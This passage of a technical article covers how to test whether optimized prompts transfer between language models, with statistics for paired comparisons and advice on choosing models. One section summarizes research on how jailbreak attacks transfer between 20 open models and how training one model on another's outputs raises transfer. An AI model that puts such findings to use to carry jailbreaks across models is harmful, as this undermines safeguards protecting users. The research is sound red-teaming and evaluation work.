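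They copied the resulting prompts unchanged to stronger models. In 36 of 48 cases, the copied prompt matched or beat the one from a full GEPA search on the receiving model. In the other 12, it scored at most about 6% lower in relative terms. The original searches cost 5.6 to 14 times less than the full searches on the OpenAI and Claude models, and 25 to 54 times less on Gemini.

This comparison favors the cheap searches, because they had a stronger model revising the prompts. In the full searches, the receiving model did both jobs. Oved and colleagues separated the two roles on IFBench, the benchmark of precise instructions, with three runs of each combination:

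| Answers during the search | Revises the prompt | Score on GPT-4.1 nano | Score on Claude Haiku 4.5 | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.2% | 39.5% ± 7.1 | $1.95 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.2% | 54.6% ± 1.0 | $3.11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | not tested | 47.1% ± 4.3 | $22.17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | not tested | 56.0% ± 1.0 | $28.52 |

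When Sonnet revised the prompts, searching on Haiku itself produced a prompt that scored only 1.4 points higher than searching on nano and copying the result to Haiku, and it cost nine times as much. Copying therefore lost little, and the cheap search beat the ordinary full search because it used a better reviser.

In the table, the two searches on nano produced prompts that did about equally well on nano, but one did 15 points better than the other on Haiku. Two prompts with similar scores on the source model can therefore differ greatly in how well they transfer to another.

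Oved and colleagues suspect that portable prompts are more explicit. A strong model can fill gaps in its instructions, so a search on it may produce a vaguer prompt, whereas a weak model needs everything spelled out. In 40 of 52 comparisons, the prompt from the search on the weak model was longer than the one from the search on the strong model, and it usually contained more commands and prohibitions. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, prompts cut down too far for one model transferred badly, which fits this idea. But the link between explicitness and portability is only a correlation, and the explicit wording may come from the strong reviser. The prompts from the weak-model searches also used capitals much more heavily, a kind of emphasis Anthropic recommends softening for some newer models.

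A tuned prompt's score on the new model should be compared with the untrained starting prompt's score on that model. One tuned prompt scored about 27 points higher on GPT-5.6 Luna than on nano, but the starting prompt gained the same amount. The method also needs a cheap model that can solve at least a few of the problems, because otherwise the search can't tell which prompts are better. A longer prompt also costs more per query. On HotpotQA with Haiku, that extra cost would cancel the savings after about 50,000 queries, unless the provider discounts repeated text.

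### General system prompts

An instruction that helps with many tasks might seem less likely to depend on one model. In *SPRIG*, Zhang, Ergen and colleagues (2026) searched for system prompts, the general instructions that come before any particular task. They started from 9,000 sentences and combined, reordered, deleted and rephrased them over 25 rounds. Testing every combination on all 42 benchmarks would have been impractical, so they first used a small trained model to predict which ones would do well.

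The search used three fairly small open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On unseen questions from the same benchmarks, the optimized system prompts improved the average score by about 10% over a blank prompt, nearly as much as separate prompts tuned for each task. Sentences about how to work, such as advice to break a problem down first, became more common during the search. Sentences that assign the model a role survived less often than chance would predict.

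According to the paper's abstract, these prompts carry over between model families, sizes and languages. According to its introduction, however, their effect on larger models is minimal. The two claims are compatible if "carry over" mostly means that the prompts do no harm on larger models. The effect may be small because larger models already break problems down without being told. In that case, the advice is general, but it helps only models that don't already follow it.

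### When a model-specific gain is legitimate

A useful rule can lose its value when the model improves. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes removing over 80% of the system prompt of the programming agent Claude Code for newer models such as Claude Opus 5, with no measurable loss on the company's coding evaluations. One deleted rule was to write no code comments by default. Anthropic says that older models often wrote incorrect comments without this rule, and that it accepted the rule would sometimes be wrong for users who wanted comments. The new prompt instead includes an instruction to write code that matches the surrounding code.

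Anthropic gives no figures for the older models, so the size of the original benefit is unknown. But if its account is right, a transfer test to a new model would have shown little or no gain from the comment rule, even though the rule had prevented real mistakes on the older ones.

A gain on one model is legitimate tuning if it holds on held-out examples with that model and an independent check confirms that the output is better for its purpose. The gain doesn't need to carry over to other models, because people who use a product only see answers from the model it runs on. A prompt that improves its score only by supplying keywords that a judge model scores highly fails this standard even on the source model.

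A developer who tunes a prompt on one model should describe the gain as specific to that model and test the prompt again when the model changes. Comparing two models using a prompt tuned for only one of them would also be misleading, because part of the difference in their scores would come from the tuning, and the other model might score as well with a prompt tuned for it.

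## How to run and read a cross-model transfer test

Running a finished prompt unchanged on other models is simple. Most of the effort in a transfer test goes into ruling out other reasons for a change in score, such as easier questions, a weak baseline prompt or chance.

### Two changes and four scores

A prompt can stop helping when the examples change or when the model changes, so the test should vary both. This gives four gains over the baseline prompt. The numbers here are invented:

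| | Source model | Receiving model |
|---|---|---|
| Examples used in the search | +12 | +7 |
| Held-out examples | +8 | +3 |

The +12 is close to what an optimizer reports, and it mixes real improvement with luck and with fit to the examples and the model. Changing the examples lowers it by 4 points to the native gain of +8, and then changing the model lowers it by another 5 points to the transferred gain of +3. The 5-point drop measures fit to the source model if the receiving model had as much room to improve.

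People often skip the receiving model's +7 on the search examples, but it helps explain the 4-point drop. The receiving model also gains 4 points more on the search examples than on new ones, although it took no part in the search. The prompt's text must therefore contain something that suits those examples, perhaps an answer copied from one of them. If the receiving model had gained 3 points on both sets, the source model's extra 4 points would more likely be due to luck in selecting the prompt, because such luck doesn't carry over to another model.

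Rerunning the winning prompt on the search examples also removes some of the luck from its score. When *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* did this, the gain was 0.090 on the 24 search tasks and 0.079 on 500 held-out tasks. This shows little sign of overfitting, though 24 tasks are too few to measure such a small difference. The paper calls the validation gain minus the held-out gain the "gaming gap". The name is misleading because luck in selecting the prompt can also produce a gap.

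### The procedure and its controls

1. Before the search, choose the source model, the receiving models, the held-out examples and the smallest gain that would matter in practice.
2. Write a careful prompt by hand, about as long as the optimizer's prompts usually are.
3. Run the optimizer at least three times on the source model. Choose the winning prompts on validation examples, never on the test.
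4. Run the same optimizer on each receiving model.
5. Run every prompt on every model with the same settings and save the result for each item. Run the baseline prompt twice.
6. Apply an independent check to outputs from the baseline and optimized prompts.
7. Calculate each gain item by item, with its standard error.

The second baseline run shows how much results vary when nothing has changed. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* ran its initial prompt twice and found that at most 0.7% of outputs newly broke any given requirement the second time. A larger increase after optimization would therefore need another explanation.

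Comparing the optimized prompt with the hand-written one shows whether the search found anything a competent person would have missed. Without that comparison, the gain may only reflect how poor the starting prompt was, as it largely did when ESPO started from deliberately weak prompts. Whoever writes the prompt by hand shouldn't see the optimized one first, because borrowing from it would make the two look equally good.

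The receiving model's own optimized prompt gives an estimate of how much that model could improve, but not an upper limit. In *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?*, one transferred prompt beat Qwen3.5-4B's own optimized prompt on questions about charts.

A single optimization run can easily mislead. In 17 of the 54 runs in the study of unscored requirements, the optimizer failed to raise its target score on the test. Thirteen of these were on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions about form, where the initial prompt already scored about 91%. Someone who ran the search once might have had no gain on the original model to transfer. Reporting every run, not just the best, also shows whether a transferred gain comes from the method or from one lucky prompt.

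The independent check can be a program if the task has clear requirements. The same study checked whether the model cited only titles that appeared in the input, kept answers within 20 words, and declined to answer unanswerable questions. On SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading questions, some of them unanswerable, failures to decline fell by 2.0 to 5.7 points after optimization. This check was probably not fully independent, since a correct refusal would also raise the score that guided the search. For open-ended writing, people usually have to rate the outputs without knowing which prompt produced them; the preamble experiment would have looked like a success without its human ratings.

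### How large an error to expect

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The benchmark score therefore has a standard error, which measures how far it typically falls from the score on the whole set. Miller recommends paired analysis, which compares results question by question.

Suppose that each answer is right or wrong. Let c be the share of items on which the result changes between the two prompts, in either direction, and let g be the gain. Each item contributes +1, 0 or −1 to the comparison, so with n items the standard error of the gain is

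SE = √( (c − g²) / n )

In the text-inference study by Chlenski and colleagues, which used 400 items, a transferred prompt changed 9.6% of a model's answers on average. Some of those changes were from one wrong answer to another, so c is at most 0.096 for a typical pair of models. The standard error is therefore at most √(0.096/400), or about 1.5 percentage points.

An unpaired comparison uses only the two accuracies. Near 60% accuracy, its standard error is √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4/400), or about 3.5 points. Pairing gives a smaller error because about nine items in ten have the same result with both prompts and add no noise to the difference.

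Now suppose the transferred gain is 2 points, or eight more correct answers out of 400. If 38 results changed, 23 improved and 15 got worse. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to +5 points, so the prompt may have no effect or do slight harm. If improvements and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. The unpaired calculation would give a wider interval, from about −5 to +9 points.

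One can also work out how many items a test needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain δ at the usual 5% significance level, Miller's formula becomes roughly

n ≈ 7.85 · c / δ²

With c = 0.096 and δ = 0.02, this is about 1,900 items. With 400 items, the test would reliably detect only gains of about 4.3 points or more.

The 9.6% is an average over pairs of models, so individual pairs can exceed it. When Chlenski and colleagues gave Llama 4 Maverick's prompt to the very small Qwen 2.5 0.5B, 46% of the answers changed. The standard error for that cell could be as high as 3.4 points, and pairing would barely reduce it. One should therefore calculate c separately for each cell.

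A small net change can also result from many individual results changing in opposite directions. On LegalBench-Hearsay, a legal classification task, Mitra and Mahmud found that 13 to 17 results changed, about 27% to 35% of the test set, for a net change of one correct answer. The standard error of that net change is about 8 points. Reporting the numbers of improved and worsened items separately, as they did, lets readers calculate this error.

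Sampling several answers to each question reduces the part of the error that comes from randomness in the model's answers. Miller calculates that going from one answer to four halves the variance in an idealized case where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. In that case, even unlimited answers would cut the single-answer variance by only two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

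Miller advises against setting the model's temperature to zero to remove the randomness in its answers. At temperature zero, the model always gives its most likely answer. In the same idealized case, it would then always get right a question that it used to answer correctly 60% of the time, and always get a 40% question wrong. The variance is then the same as with one random answer per question, but averaging more answers can no longer reduce it.

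All these calculations assume the items are independent. When several questions share a passage, or one question appears in several languages, the true standard error can be much larger. On DROP, a set of reading questions grouped by passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for the groups and 0.44 without. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does both paired and grouped calculations.

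### Cells of a grid share their errors

The cells of a transfer grid share data, so they are not independent experiments. Every gain in a receiving model's column subtracts the same baseline score, so if that model scored low by chance with the baseline prompt, every other prompt will look better on it. If the scores have equal and independent random errors, the errors of two gains in one column have a correlation of one half. Cells in different columns still share the test items, so a test set that happens to suit one prompt's advice can raise that prompt's whole row.

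In the text-inference grid, the 110 transfers lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on average. Suppose each transfer's result had a standard error of 1.5 points. If the errors were independent, the average would have a standard error of only about 0.15 points, and the loss would be far too large to be chance. If the errors all moved together, the standard error of the average would still be 1.5 points, and the loss could easily be chance. The real standard error is somewhere between these two values.

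Resampling the test set gives an estimate of the average gain's standard error. Each repetition draws 400 items at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the whole grid from those items. An item's results for every prompt and model must stay together. After about a thousand repetitions, the standard deviation of the average gains is the estimated standard error. It accounts for the choice of items, but not for the choice of models or for luck in the search.

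Large grids also produce false positives. If 49 transfers had no real effect, testing each one at the 5% level would still give two or three significant results on average.

### Similar models and shared weaknesses

A gain on five receiving models sounds like five confirmations, but it may be closer to one if the models are much alike. Suppose that the gains on k models have an average correlation r. Averaging them is then about as informative as averaging

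k / ( 1 + (k − 1)r )

independent models. With r = 0.5, three models count as 1.5 and ten count as 1.8. Adding more models of the same kind helps very little.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* studied how well similarity between models predicts transfer. It tested 33 kinds of attack on 20 open models, giving 380 ordered pairs of source and receiving model. The first author, Angell (2026), described the setup in a talk. The models came from three families and had between 500 million and 70 billion weights. The researchers used 313 harmful requests, sampled ten responses to each attack prompt, and used a judge model to determine whether the attack had succeeded.

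To measure similarity, they gave every model the same harmless prompts, not the attacks, and recorded the internal vector at the last token, at a comparable depth in each network. Then they found which prompts lay closest to one another in each model. Two models count as similar if the same prompts lie close together in both. This works even if the models have different vector lengths or split text into tokens differently, but it requires access to the weights.

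Attacks transferred more often when the two models were similar and when the attack had worked strongly on the source model. Angell called the correlation between similarity and transfer loose, though it was tighter among models with at least 14 billion weights. No highly similar pair had low transfer. Pairs from different families were generally less similar, which Angell thought unsurprising, since models in one family may share training data or have been trained on one another's outputs.

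A correlation like this could reflect some other shared property, so the team changed the similarity directly. In three pairs of models, they trained one model on the other's answers to harmless requests. This raised the similarity from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair, and attacks found on the newly trained model carried over more often in all three. This is good evidence that similarity matters, although the training could have changed other things about the models too, and three pairs is a small sample.

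Someone at the talk objected that a model before and after refusal training would have nearly the same internal vectors for harmless prompts but refuse very differently. Angell replied that harmless prompts are a weaker basis for a prediction, so finding a correlation anyway is a stronger result. Still, the measure may miss a difference in resistance, which limits how one can use it.

The study is about refusals rather than ordinary tasks, so its results may not apply directly to prompts for arithmetic or chess. But it shows why a prompt's success on a second model from the same family is weak evidence that the prompt is general.

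### Choosing the receiving models

Models from different developers can still behave alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Models from the same developer or with the same base architecture agreed more, and so did more accurate models. But a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the paper found no public statement linking them.

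*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. These correlations overstate how alike the models are because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular flaw. When questions have several wrong answers, a better measure is how often models give the same wrong answer.

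Model family is not a reliable guide either. In the baseline runs of Chlenski and colleagues, the Qwen models' answers were less alike than those of models from different families were on average, even with the unusually small Qwen model excluded.

The baseline runs needed for the transfer test already contain the data for a better choice of models. They can be used to calculate how often each candidate gives the same wrong answer as the source model, and candidates that do so less often are preferable. Similar answers are only a rough guide to similar gains, as the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on text inference showed, but the calculation takes little compute and would identify a pair like the Google and Writer models.

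It also makes sense to include one close relative of the source model. If even that model does not benefit, the prompt may depend on very fine details of the source model, or the test may contain a mistake. The remaining models should come from other families and have no known training on the source model's outputs. At least one should work differently, for instance by reasoning at length before it answers. If the search used several source models, none of them can serve as a receiving model. It is also better to avoid close relatives of the model that wrote the prompts, because they may respond unusually well to its style.

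Each receiving model needs room to improve. A model that already answers 97% of the questions correctly can't show a 5-point gain. Results from several of the strongest models may also be less independent than they appear, because accurate models tend to make the same mistakes.

### What each outcome supports

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on the search examples only | The prompt fits those examples or won by luck | Whether another search would do better |
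| Native gain but no transferred gain; the receiving model gains from its own prompt | The benefit depends on the source model | Whether it is a useful correction or an exploit |
| Native gain but no transferred gain; no prompt helps the receiving model | The receiving model is hard to help | Whether the prompt suits only the source model |
| Transferred gain no larger than the hand-written prompt's | The baseline lacked useful information | Whether the search was worth its cost |
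| Transferred gain larger than the hand-written prompt's, and the independent check improves | A general improvement, for models and tasks like those tested | Other tasks and less similar models |
| Transferred gain, but the independent check does not improve | A weakness that the models share or a flaw in the scoring | Whether the check could have detected a real improvement |

Ordinary wording often transfers badly between models, so failed transfer does not prove that a prompt is an exploit. *The language of prompting* (Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova, 2023) tested five models on sets of handwritten prompts, 550 in all, using 500 items from each data set. The prompts within each set differed in one grammatical feature or one word. On one data set of film reviews, changing "must" to "would" in questions such as "Must you find this movie review positive?" raised the accuracy of LLaMA 30B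 by 10.4 points and lowered that of OPT 30B by 8.9.

An optimizer that tried both words on LLaMA would choose "would" for its large gain there, but the transfer test on OPT would show a large loss. That loss doesn't make "would" an attack on LLaMA. The same change raised OPT's accuracy by 3.3 points on another set of film reviews, so the word isn't consistently good or bad for OPT.

Showing that a prompt is an exploit requires evidence from the source model itself that the score rises while the independent check stays flat or gets worse.

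The test also has to distinguish a failed transfer from an inconclusive result. With 400 items and a standard error of 1.5 points, an observed difference of zero can't rule out a true gain of 2 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes two useful precautions, which are to include cases with a known effect, to confirm that the test can detect one, and to decide in advance how small a difference counts as none. For a prompt test, one such case could be a prompt that leaves out the list of permitted answers. If the test can't detect the resulting loss, then finding no transferred gain is only weak evidence that the gain didn't transfer.

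### When the system is optimized again for each model

A paper may also describe its method as generalizing across models after running a new search on each one. This shows that the optimizer works on several models, but it does not test whether any prompt transfers. The tests of ESPO and of the trained puzzle rewriter both used new prompts for each model. In contrast, *APO-DD* tests transfer in its section on generalization across language models by using one model's prompts on another without further optimization.

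Some experiments reuse part of what was optimized and refit the rest for each new model. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) optimized a set of questions about a text for the model Jev and used logistic regression to turn the answers into a label. It then tested transfer by having four other models answer the same questions. Accuracy rose by 14.6 to 20.3 points, but the study also refitted the regression and the choice of which questions to use for each model. The questions did carry over in some form, but measuring how much they would have helped without the refitting would require keeping Jev's regression and selection of questions as well.

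"Transfer" can also refer to a change of examples. In the deep-research agent study, it means the gain on new topics with the same model. Readers comparing results from different papers may first want to check which parts of the system stayed fixed, and whether the model, the examples or both were new.
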